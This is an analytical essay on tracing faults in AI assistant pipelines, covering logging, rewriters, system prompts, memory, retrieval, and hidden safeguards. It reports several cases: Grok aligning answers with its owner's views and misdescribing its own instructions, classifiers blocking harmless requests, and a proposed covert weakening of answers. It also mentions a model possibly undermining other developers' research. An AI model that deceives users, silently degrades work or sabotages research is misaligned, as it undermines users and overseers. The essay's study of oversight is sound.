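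If any of the five records is missing, at least one fault could be blamed on the wrong cause or missed. Without the text as received, the loss of the patient's weight looks like a typing error by the pharmacist. Without the context, the use of the old formulary looks like the model's mistake. Without the identifiers, a weaker model's omission could be mistaken for chance variation in the right model's output. Without the raw answer, a deleted dose could be mistaken for vagueness by the model. Without the delivered answer, the hospital's file contains a good dose and no sign that the pharmacist never received it.

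Steering is the hardest of the five to catch because it adds nothing to the assembled context. The hospital's evidence is a vague raw answer, which could also be due to chance, and whatever the identifiers reveal. Camargo proposes a manifest of hashes for each deployment, covering the weights, the system prompt, retrieval, both kinds of steering and the sampler. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. If the steering hash changes on the day that doses disappear from the answers, the hospital has reason to suspect steering, but it still doesn't know what the new setting does. If the steering has been there since the first day, the hash never changes, so the hospital depends on the provider to declare it.

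Logs have to record the server configuration as well as the model's name to be useful against some faults. In August 2025, Anthropic sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers. A log with only the model's name would have looked the same before, during and after the incident.

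### What the five records miss

The assembled context doesn't show what retrieval left out. Suppose the hospital's document store has a separate page that lowers the limit for children with liver disease, but the search ranks this page just below the cut-off. The context then contains the correct question and the current monograph, and an approved model does the sum correctly. All five records look normal, even though the answer is wrong for this child.

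The rewriter that dropped the weight also caused an omission, but that one was easy to find because the text as received contained the missing words. An omission is visible only when another record contains what is missing. For retrieval, that record could be a list of the passages the search considered and rejected, with their scores, or a dated copy of the document store on which technicians can repeat the search. The bug that cleared Claude's reasoning falls between these two cases. The model kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive. One saved context would have revealed little, but comparing it with the context from the previous turn would have shown that the reasoning was gone.

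One fault can also hide another. If retrieval returns the outdated formulary and the output filter deletes doses on the same day, the pharmacist receives general advice with no figure. If technicians then repair only the filter, the pharmacist will receive the outdated dose of 1,800 mg a day, which is worse than no figure. The five records show both faults, but anyone who stops at the first discrepancy will find only one.

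In two cases at Anthropic, a software change hid a separate bug. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. It removed the workaround in August 2025 because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to affect answers. In the 2026 case, an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed its reasoning suppressed the clearing bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers used.

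Two faults at the same point are even harder to diagnose. If the router picks a weaker model on the day the steering changes, both identifiers are wrong and either could explain a vague answer. Technicians would have to rerun the saved context, restoring one setting at a time and repeating each run often enough to rule out chance. The records can't replace this experiment, but they preserve the exact text required for it.

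Even a correctly located fault may remain unexplained. The records show that the filter deleted the dose, but not whether it applied a rule about self-harm or malfunctioned, or whether such a rule makes sense in a hospital. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on accountability in software engineering, quotes a technical definition under which each element of a product should establish "its reason for existing". The paper argues that a traced record includes no assessment of whether the elements meet this standard.

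If the same harm keeps recurring, the hospital needs records of the component itself. The hospital can trace a single deleted dose with the five records, but if the filter deletes doses every week, the hospital will want the filter's rule, version history and error rate on different kinds of question. Some faults are visible only across many requests. For instance, a filter might delete more answers to questions written in imperfect English. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about discrimination, which a person cannot find by auditing only their own case.

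### Two accounts of what to disclose

In the same article, Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. The article is the best-known attack on the idea that transparency alone makes automated decisions accountable. They wrote it well before today's assistants, with tax audits, visas and loans in mind.

Publishing a system's code is not enough for oversight, because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. With machine learning, the code shows how the system learned but not the rule it arrived at. If a system uses randomness, outsiders who have the code and all its inputs may still be unable to reproduce a result or rule out tampering. Systems also change, so a published rule may be obsolete by the time anyone has analysed it. Publication can also do harm by helping tax cheats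 avoid an audit or exposing private financial data. Even giving people the full history of their own case may not help, because most people aren't equipped to review it.

"Accountable Algorithms" proposes evidence of "procedural regularity", meaning that a system applied the same announced rules to everyone. The operator records its policy before knowing whom it will affect. Each decision must be reproducible from that policy and the inputs, and no interested party may control any random choices. Cryptographic methods can prove some of this while keeping the policy secret.

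A provider could use such methods to commit to one version of its output filter and later prove that this version handled the pharmacist's question. This would address any suspicion that the hospital had received special treatment. It would not show that the filter works well, and Kroll and colleagues state that a consistently applied rule can still be bad policy. Kim (2017) argues in a reply to them, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, that the causes of bias often lie outside the code, in broader social processes that technical guarantees can't address.

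A language model's behavior is also hard to reproduce. The 2025 compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Kroll and colleagues mention saving a program's entire environment so that an analyst can replay it, but they call this unwieldy.

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, consider systems that several organisations run together. They want records of what went into each decision, what the decision was and what followed from it, captured along the entire pipeline and across company boundaries. They cite Kroll and colleagues on the limits of full transparency, and they ask for less than a full record of every stage. The records would trace the flow of data and the organisations responsible for it. Auditors could then use them to decide which components' inner workings to examine in detail.

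The two proposals therefore conflict less than they seem to. Kroll and colleagues want to establish that an operator followed its stated rule, while Singh and colleagues want to find where something went wrong and who is responsible. A hospital investigating a missing dose mostly needs the second, because the assistant could apply the outdated formulary consistently to every child and still pass a check that the stated rule was followed.

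Tracing also works forwards. A hospital that discovers the old formulary can search its saved contexts for every answer that drew on that page and warn the wards concerned. Without those records, it could replace the document but would not know which children's doses need checking.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that recording has drawbacks. Software that observes all data flowing through a platform misses little but produces enormous and complicated records. Logging that programmers write into each application is more manageable, but it captures only what they thought to include. Companies also have a reason to leave things out, because the records could be evidence that makes them liable. Recording can also compromise privacy, since a hospital's saved contexts would include patients' details. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to users' conversations,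 which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined about 615,000 lines of code that the social network X had released for its feed. They started with the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the components that produced it, leaving out code that the live system never reaches. At 13 points they could trace no further because X had not released the model, service, list or setting involved. They sorted components into four classes by how much an outsider can inspect. The components that decide which posts to remove and how to rank the rest fell into the two least inspectable classes.

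A smaller example is a factor in X's ranking code that lowers the rank of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. The published default is 0.75, but X can override it in the live system, so readers of the code know what the factor does but not how strongly it acts. A log entry with the value X used to rank a particular post would provide that information without X having to release more code.

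## Stages that add or change words

The exact change is easiest to record at stages that work on text, because anyone can read a reworded question or retrieved passage without understanding the software behind it. Providers already disclose some of this text, but inconsistently. In one case, developers could see it only because a company had left it exposed.

### Prompt rewriting

The best-documented examples of prompt rewriting come from image generators. People tend to type a few words, but image models do better with a detailed description, so a language model expands the request first. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 worked this way in 2023, and developers could read the expanded prompt in the response's "revised_prompt" field.

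Current models still have the field. When a developer requests a picture through a chat model such as GPT-5.5, the chat model automatically revises the prompt and the field contains the new wording, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Image generation* explains that developers can also send a prompt straight to an image model. OpenAI's *Images* lists the field as optional for that route, so a developer can't count on getting it.

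Google's image model Imagen also has a rewriter. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* lists four model versions on which it runs by default, and warns that switching it off may make the pictures worse. The service returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. This limit is odd because a long prompt has more details for a rewriter to lose. A developer who describes an inhaler diagram in 60 words can't see which details the rewriter kept. The developer can switch the rewriter off and compare the pictures, but two pictures from the same prompt also differ, so the rewriter may not be the cause of a difference.

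In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Users had not asked for diversity, and many concluded that Google's software was adding instructions about it to their prompts. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had overlooked requests for which a range was plainly wrong. "Tuned" could mean training, added instructions or both, so the explanation did not identify which stage was at fault. If users had been able to read the prompt that reached the image model, they could have checked it for added words.

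Showing the rewritten query would help even more in the pharmacist's case. A line above the answer reading "Searched for: maximum paracetamol dose, child" would let the pharmacist notice that the child's weight, 20 kg, was missing. Technicians can find the same omission in the log the next morning, but by then the child may have had the dose. Also, only the person who typed the question knows for certain what it meant.

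### What went wrong with Grok

A system prompt applies to every conversation, so one bad line can spoil many answers. Elon Musk's company xAI runs an assistant called Grok on the social network X. In February 2025, a change to Grok's system prompt made it briefly censor responses about Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation. xAI reversed the change and blamed an employee (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator System Prompt Transparency*, 2025).

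On May 14, someone changed the prompt again. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an unauthorized modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok around the clock. It also began publishing its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where its statement, reproduced by IT-Online, said the public could comment on "every prompt change".

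Users could detect this fault without seeing the prompt, but finding the cause was harder. Grok told users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real, but a model can invent an account of its own instructions. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide* notes that xAI did not disclose how the model had been changed or who had changed it. Grok's account roughly matched the company's, but users could not verify either one.

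In a worse failure in July, Grok praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Musk first blamed the model for being "too compliant to user prompts". A few days later xAI gave a more detailed account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. According to xAI, an update to the code upstream of the @grok account brought back deprecated instructions on the night of July 7 and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions and identified three lines as the cause. One described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third instructed it to reply like a human and be engaging.

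None of these lines mentions Hitler. They caused harm in combination with the other text in the assembled context, because a model that matches the tone of a hateful thread will produce more hate. A reviewer who saw only the system prompt could easily have approved all three. Even with the complete context, a reviewer would only have narrowed the search, and the engineers still had to experiment.

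xAI had been publishing its prompts for about two months by then. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, looked for the line about political correctness in the history of the published prompts. It wasn't there, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reported. xAI describes the collection as covering both its chat assistant and the @grok account, so the missing line belonged to a product that the collection was supposed to cover.

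Willison blamed xAI's manual updates to the collection and suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That seems right, and the two failures give further reasons to do so. An employee who evades review to change a prompt is unlikely to publish the change. A code update that revives old instructions can also bypass the public copy without anyone intending it. Manual publication covers the changes that a company knows about and is willing to show, which are the least likely to need outside scrutiny. The published copy would have to come from the text that the model actually receives to include the other changes.

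### Gaps in the published prompts

Few companies publish anything comparable. Of the seven that the Future of Life Institute compared in July 2025, only Anthropic and xAI disclosed the system prompts of their own assistants. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed none for their leading systems. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI also kept the prompts of their own services private, but they released their models' weights, so anyone hosting one of those models can write its system prompt.

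Anthropic has regularly published prompts since August 2024, but not all of them. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The prompt updates also don't apply to the service developers use to build their own products, so a hospital with a Claude-based assistant would learn little from them about its own system.

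The published version also omits the descriptions of Claude's tools. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compared it with a leaked copy and counted 6,471 tokens of instructions for the search tool alone. One instruction limited each answer to a single quotation of fewer than 15 words. A pharmacist who asked for the exact wording of a monograph could have received a paraphrase and been unable to find the reason in the published prompt.

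Partial publication still helps readers detect changes. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, arranged the published versions by date and extracted the differences. One new section says that if a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no specific numbers on diet or exercise anywhere else in the conversation. A dietitian whose questions triggered that rule would get vague answers, but could guess why after reading the published text.

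The dietitian could not confirm the guess, because a published prompt shows the rule but not whether it was applied in a particular case. Anthropic's May 2025 prompt also instructed Claude not to say why it can't or won't help, on the grounds that explanations come across as "preachy and annoying". Users can't easily contest a rule if they don't know it was applied, though omitting explanations may make conversations more pleasant.

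The text of a prompt doesn't show how strongly it affects the model. Orange makes this point about leaked prompts, and it also applies to published ones. Measuring the effect requires an experiment.

### How much a hidden line can change

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They described the user as a member of one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Christians or people with a chronic illness, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. They then asked the model for 200 words on each of the 50 groups, producing 2,500 responses per model for each placement.

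A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each described group j, the researchers took the highest and the lowest score across all the audiences i and subtracted one from the other:

B(j) = max s(i, j) − min s(i, j).

B is zero if a model describes centrists in the same tone to everyone, and large if it flatters them to one audience and insults them to another. The team averaged B over the 50 groups and subtracted the average for the user's message from the average for the system prompt. A positive result means the model adapted its tone to the audience more when the information was in the system prompt.

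| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, and that they lacked courage when it identified the user as a nationalist. When the users stated their politics themselves, both got a neutral description of centrists.

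In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants, loans and disaster relief. The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt described the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. The two orders agree on five of the six pairs of patients, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. When the description of the user was explicit, putting it in the system prompt moved rankings further from the baseline than putting it in the user's message did, in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku.

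The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the description in the system prompt came with an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message said only "I am" followed by the group. The extra instruction may account for some of the difference. The models also date from 2024, so the sizes of the effects may not hold for current ones.

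The flaw matters less for oversight than for the claim in the paper's title, because users got a different answer due to a line they had not written, whether the cause was its position or its wording. Users who mention their own politics can guess why an answer leans one way, but they have no reason to suspect a description that a deployer inserted.

Neumann and colleagues also point out that providers, deployers and other developers can each add instructions, and that each usually sees only its own. If a hospital's assistant began to favour some patients over others, the hospital couldn't tell whether its own instructions, the provider's or the combination had caused it. Only the party that runs the model is sure to have the complete context, so the hospital's own records may lack the provider's instructions unless the contract requires them to be shared.

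### Memory

Memory notes are often short statements about the user, and Neumann and colleagues tested a condition that resembles them fairly well. Instead of naming a group, this condition listed things the person likes, does and values. In most models, these hints moved the rankings further from the baseline than naming the group did. A memory that doesn't mention a user's religion could therefore still affect answers through notes about food and holidays.

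Users cannot learn much from published prompts about what a system stores or retrieves from past conversations. Willison lists Claude tools for searching past conversations and fetching recent chats, but Anthropic does not publish either tool's description. A leaked GPT-5 prompt that Orange analysed forbids storing a person's ethnic origin or religion unless the user asks for it. Even if the leak is genuine, it proves only that the rule existed. Users would have to see the stored notes to check whether the system followed it.

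A memory can also fail by losing text, as when Claude Code kept clearing its earlier reasoning in 2026, but a wrong note is probably the greater danger for the hospital. If the assistant has stored "works on the adult ward" about a pharmacist who has since moved to paediatrics, it might answer an ambiguous question with an adult dose. Technicians would see nothing wrong with the note, because it was once true and the software retrieved it correctly. The pharmacist would quickly spot the mistake if the notes used for an answer appeared beside it.

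### Retrieval and its hidden queries

When ChatGPT searches the web, it writes several queries of its own, sometimes three and sometimes a dozen, each on a different aspect of the user's question. Until March 2026, anyone who inspected the traffic between their browser and OpenAI's servers could read these queries in a field named "search_model_queries". Search Engine Journal's *The Shortcut Behind Some AI Optimization Tools* (2026) describes the small industry that used this field to sell companies information about what ChatGPT searched for when people asked about their products. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, and within days practitioners noticed that the queries were no longer visible. Nobody outside the company knows whether it removed them deliberately.

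Search Engine Journal expresses little sympathy for the firms that lost their data, since OpenAI had never documented the field or promised to keep it. An auditor who relied on the field would have lost the data too. The queries matter for oversight as well as marketing, because they are a form of prompt rewriting and determine which documents the search can find. If all the queries about a 20 kg child leave out the word "child", the model will get pages about adults, however good the search engine is.

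Grok had a failure of this kind in July 2025. When users asked what it "thought" about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before answering, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). xAI said the model had inferred that it should align itself with the company or its owner. Someone who saw only the answers could have taken them for the model's own judgement, but the searches showed that it was looking for Musk's opinion. Although the searches revealed the problem, xAI fixed it at a different stage, by changing the system prompt.

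Chat assistants usually offer citations as evidence of where an answer came from, but citations name only pages that passed every step of the selection. If eight queries return ten pages each, the software might rank the 80 results and pass the top 12 to the model, which cites three. The reader can check those three, but the other nine may also have influenced the answer. The remaining 68 never reached the model, and the reader can't tell whether one of them was the current monograph. The 80 results also leave out any pages that none of the queries could have found.

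Each of these gaps needs a different record. The assembled context shows the nine uncited pages. A list of rejected results shows the 68 that were left out, the kind of omission that the hospital's five records didn't capture. For pages that the search never found, the most useful record is the queries, because a reader can see what they didn't cover.

### The case for confidential prompts

Companies keep system prompts private mainly to protect their know-how and their security. A firm may spend months finding the instructions that make an assistant reliable, and a competitor could copy them in minutes. A prompt may also describe the limits that an attacker wants to get around. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a widely used guide to software security, gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt states the daily transaction limit.

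OWASP advises against treating a system prompt as a secret or using it as a security control. The bank's own software should enforce the limit, so that knowing it gives an attacker no advantage. Prompts should not contain passwords or access keys. Secrecy is also unreliable, because outsiders keep obtaining prompts that companies meant to hide.

This weakens the security argument considerably. Attackers can often get the hidden text and auditors can't, so secrecy hinders oversight more than it hinders attacks. The argument for protecting know-how is stronger. A company needn't publish its prompt just because it may leak, and a small deployer whose product is mostly a good prompt could be harmed if competitors copied it. Leaks are also a poor substitute for disclosure, since nobody outside the company can be sure that a leaked copy is complete or current. But protecting know-how is a reason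 to keep the text from competitors, and it has little force against showing the text in confidence to an auditor or to a hospital that has to explain a wrong dose.

### Who needs to see which text

How much an overseer needs to see depends mostly on who can recognise the fault. The table lists the minimum visibility each task requires, assuming everyone concerned already knows the stage exists.

| Stage | Detection | Attribution | Correction | Contesting |
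|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriter | The reworded question, to the user | Both versions, to technicians | The rewriter's rule, to whoever runs it | The reworded question, to the user |
| System prompt | The fact and date of a change, to deployers and auditors | The full text in force, to the investigator | The full text of each layer, to whoever maintains it | The rule that affected the answer, to the user |
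| Memory | The notes used, to the user | The notes used, to technicians | The stored notes, to the user, with the means to edit them | The notes used, to the user |
| Retrieval | Sources with their dates, to the user | Queries, passages and rejected results, to technicians | The ranking rule and the document store, to the deployer | Sources and queries, to the user |

Users need the most detailed level of visibility into rewriting and memory, and providers give up little by granting it. The text is short, concerns the user's own words, and reveals almost nothing about how the software works. Technicians need more detail about retrieval than users do. A user would gain little from a list of 68 rejected pages but a good deal from seeing that the monograph behind an answer dates from 2012.

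System prompts are harder to disclose selectively because the instructions are themselves the added text. A company can show how its rewriter changed a question without revealing the rewriter's instructions, but it can't show what a system prompt added without revealing the prompt. But some oversight tasks don't require the full prompt. A deployer can detect a change from a version number and date, and a user can contest a refusal after learning the one rule behind it. Only attribution requires the whole text, and only investigators need to see it. In July 2025 all the investigators worked for xAI, so everyone else had to rely on the company's account of which three lines were responsible.

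## Stages that block, reroute or weaken an answer

Classifiers, routers, steering and output filters often leave no text to read, unlike the stages that add or change words. The user gets an error message, a reply from a different model, or an answer with something missing, and may not notice the last two.

### A refusal and a weakened answer

If steering or an output filter removes the dose from an answer, a pharmacist still gets a fluent, polite reply and will probably assume it is the best the assistant can do. A pharmacist who got an error message instead would know there was no answer and look up the dose in the drug's monograph.

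When a system refuses a request, users can go elsewhere or complain, but if it weakens the answer without telling them, they have no reason to do either and may draw a false conclusion. For example, a programmer who asks for help with a sound design and gets weak suggestions may decide that the design is bad.

Rerouting a request to another model can resemble either blocking or weakening an answer. A weaker model often answers correctly, and a label with its name is enough for the user to know to check the answer. Without the label, the user unknowingly gets a weaker answer whenever the second model does worse than the first would have.

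Some weakening comes from the model's training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes "safe completions", in which the model gives the most helpful answer it can within safety limits, sometimes by answering only part of a question or staying at a general level. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to explain its refusals, but does not say the same about partial answers. Because the training is the same for every user, outsiders can measure its effects by testing the model. The effects of a stage that acts on only a few requests are harder to measure.

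An output filter can easily avoid weakening an answer silently by leaving a notice where it removed something. For GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, OpenAI runs extra checks on some requests about cybersecurity and biology, and if the answer fails, the user sees "This content can't be shown". Some web filters instead conceal the block by returning a false error page, and some platforms hide a user's posts without telling the user.

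### The safeguards of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, with the same weights and more safeguards, went to the public. In its launch post, Anthropic described new classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or for distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Flagged requests go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable, and Anthropic promised to tell users every time this happens.

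Anthropic said fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that it had set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests so that it could release the model sooner. The classifiers caught most requests in biology and chemistry. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the launch, though Fable soon answered it normally.

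The launch post listed only these subjects. Page 13 of the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and risks, described a further safeguard for frontier AI development. This means work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for them. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) copied the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Under the original wording, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user", and Fable would keep answering, but less effectively, instead of falling back to a different model.

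Anthropic named three methods as examples. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the system adds to the model's internal activations. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often as an add-on that the provider can switch on for selected requests. A copy of the assembled context would reveal a modified prompt, and a complete record of the configuration would reveal a steering vector or fine-tuned weights. But these changes happen on Anthropic's servers, so a company that built a product on Fable would have seen the right model name and a plausible answer.

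Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its stated reason for the safeguard was that Claude could speed up other developers who were building equally dangerous systems with weaker precautions. The terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but that ban does little to stop the developers most willing to ignore it.

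Deliberately weakening a model can have side effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. Anthropic measured these failures as possible signs of distress in the model and reports that the launched version did not increase them. A user who encountered one would have seen only a confused answer.

### Two days of objections

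The passage drew protests within hours. Goldman (2026) collected several for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, and they contain two separate complaints.

One objection is to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". According to Understanding AI, he wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage".

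The other complaint would apply even if the restriction were disclosed. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, objected that concentrating these abilities slows science, including medical research that uses AI.

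Late on June 10, Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy but kept the restriction. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". On June 11, Anthropic replaced the description in the card and noted the change in the changelog. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely.

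Some reports confused rerouting, which users could see, with the hidden safeguard, which involved no second model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says researchers found that Fable would "quietly reroute requests to a lesser model". The researchers learned about the hidden safeguard from Anthropic's own card.

Under the revised card, a flagged request about frontier AI development gets the same treatment as one about cybersecurity or biology. The form of notice depends on how the user reaches the model.

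| Access | What happens to a flagged request | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | The most recent Opus model answers | The app names the model that answered |
| Messages API, Anthropic's service for developers, by default | The system blocks the request | The response gives a reason with a category |
| Messages API, if the developer opts in | A designated fallback model answers | The response data records the fallback |
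| Some other Claude interfaces | The most recent Opus model answers, and nobody can switch this off | The software receives a "session event" |

Only the apps are certain to tell a person that a question was blocked. A hospital that built its assistant on the Messages API might not show the category to the pharmacist, but it could count the blocked questions in each category and complain when harmless ones were blocked.

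Counts of how often a safeguard triggers also help in interpreting tests of the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but according to the card, 20.9% of Fable's trials triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8, which may explain the gap between their scores. If the safeguard had been hidden, an outside tester would have published the lower score as the model's ability. The 20.9% is also far above the 5% of sessions that Anthropic gave as an upper limit for ordinary use, so an average over all traffic is a poor guide to how often safeguards affect people whose work is close to a restricted subject.

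### The argument for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic defended its original choice even as it reversed it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reproduces the statement in full. Its argument runs roughly like this:

- A visible safeguard can be probed, because each notice shows that a request triggered it.
- A safeguard that people can probe has to be broad, or they will find the gaps.
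- A broad safeguard stops more harmless requests.
- A hidden safeguard gives no such notice, so it can be narrow and stop very few.
- Hiding the safeguard is therefore better for almost all users.

Notices help people who want to test a safeguard's limits. If the safeguard is hidden, they can still detect that answers have been weakened, but they need many answers to learn what one notice would have told them. According to a clarification that thezvi reports, the hidden version was aimed mainly at foreign adversaries. Secrecy may work worst against them, because a rival laboratory with its own test questions and a large budget is better placed than a doctoral student to detect a drop in quality.

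Companies can also respond to probing by monitoring traffic rather than making safeguards broader. With Fable, Anthropic began to keep all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. A company that sees one account sending hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question can act on the pattern. Monitoring won't catch everyone, and people who use many accounts are harder to spot, but it weakens the argument that a visible safeguard must be broad.

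Visible safeguards probably stop more harmless requests in the short run. Anthropic warned that its change would "unfortunately mean more false positives", though it didn't estimate how many. It is less clear how long this will last, since the statement also says that robust safeguards take time to get right. The classifiers were broad at launch partly because of the early release. The card for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, says the new version allows some searching for software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 would have blocked. Anthropic narrowed that safeguard within three months, even though it had been visible throughout.

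A claim of "very few false positives" is also hard to verify when the safeguard is hidden. Anthropic can review samples of the requests the safeguard flags, but the people who sent them can't report a mistake they don't know about. For the visible version, Anthropic asked users to report wrong decisions through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form, and said the reports help it tune the classifiers. Without these reports, a hidden safeguard's errors can last longer, even if it makes fewer of them.

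The last step infers less harm from fewer stopped requests, which fails if a hidden mistake does much more harm than a visible one. When the safeguard is visible, the user knows the answer came from Opus 4.8, but when it is hidden, the user may waste a week on bad advice. A hidden safeguard also harms users it never affects, because they can't rule it out. Thezvi argues that if people worry about 3% of their requests, the hidden safeguard does more harm than a visible one that acts on 0.3% of requests, even though that is ten times the rate Anthropic estimates for the hidden one.

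A rough calculation supports him. Let b be the harm from one visible fallback. If 0.3% of requests trigger a fallback, the average harm per request is 0.003b. If users worry about 3% of requests, and each worry does a tenth as much harm as a fallback, the average is 0.03 × 0.1b = 0.003b. The averages are equal even before counting the harm from the weakened answers themselves. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and the worries may have faded after a few weeks. Still, the calculation shows that 0.03% is the wrong figure to judge the policy by.

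The safeguard would have made benchmark results less reliable. Understanding AI reports the worry that the restrictions would keep academics from testing the model or doing AI research in the public interest. The safeguard acted on work that speeds up AI development. Outsiders have good reason to track this ability, and Anthropic's own risk policy sets a threshold for it. Anthropic gives selected external evaluators access to different versions of its models, so they might have received one without the safeguard. Everyone else would have tested the weakened version and could have concluded that AI was further from automating AI research than it was.

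Anthropic's card, in its assessment of the risk of model misbehavior, lists the possibility that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. An engineer at such a developer who suspected this would look for unexpectedly poor answers on the same subjects that the hidden safeguard covered. The engineer could not have told from outside whether the model was misbehaving or the safeguard was working. Thezvi also notes the tension between the two parts of the card.

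His strongest defence is that every AI company inhibits some of its models' answers in ways users can't see, mostly through training, so the critics were really arguing about degree. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an unrestricted model exists. But a trained inhibition is part of the model that everyone tests, whereas Fable's safeguard would have given some customers a worse product under the same name. A closer comparison is a hidden line in a system prompt, which many of the same critics routinely tolerate.

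### Whether disclosing the rule was enough

Before anyone complained, Anthropic had disclosed in the card that the safeguard existed, which subject it covered, how it might work and roughly how often it would act. This provided the first of the four levels of visibility and much of the second, but Anthropic withheld notice of each event and any explanation of what had changed.

That was enough for researchers to contest the policy and get it changed within two days, without anyone having to show that the safeguard had affected them. They could do this because a few people read page 13. The launch post, which far more people would have read, presented Fable's new safeguards as working by fallback with notice.

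For an individual user, the rule without the event is close to useless, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers to hard technical questions are poor for ordinary reasons, and that the safeguard weakens 0.03% of all requests. The probability that a given poor answer is due to the safeguard is then

0.0003 / (0.0003 + 0.9997 × 0.02) ≈ 1.5%.

For most users, a poor answer is therefore more likely to come from the model or their own question than from the safeguard. But the safeguard's effect was concentrated in a few organisations. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would weaken 30% of their requests, and the same formula gives about a 96% chance that it caused any poor answer they received. Both figures would be lower if these organisations sent more of the traffic.

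Knowing the rule helps users only if they can tell whether it applies to them. Someone building a training system for a leading laboratory could have guessed that it did, but a doctoral student writing similar code for a small model could not, because users could not see how the classifier separated "frontier" development from other work. Anthropic said the safeguard would not affect most AI research, but the student had no way to check whether it affected a particular piece of code.

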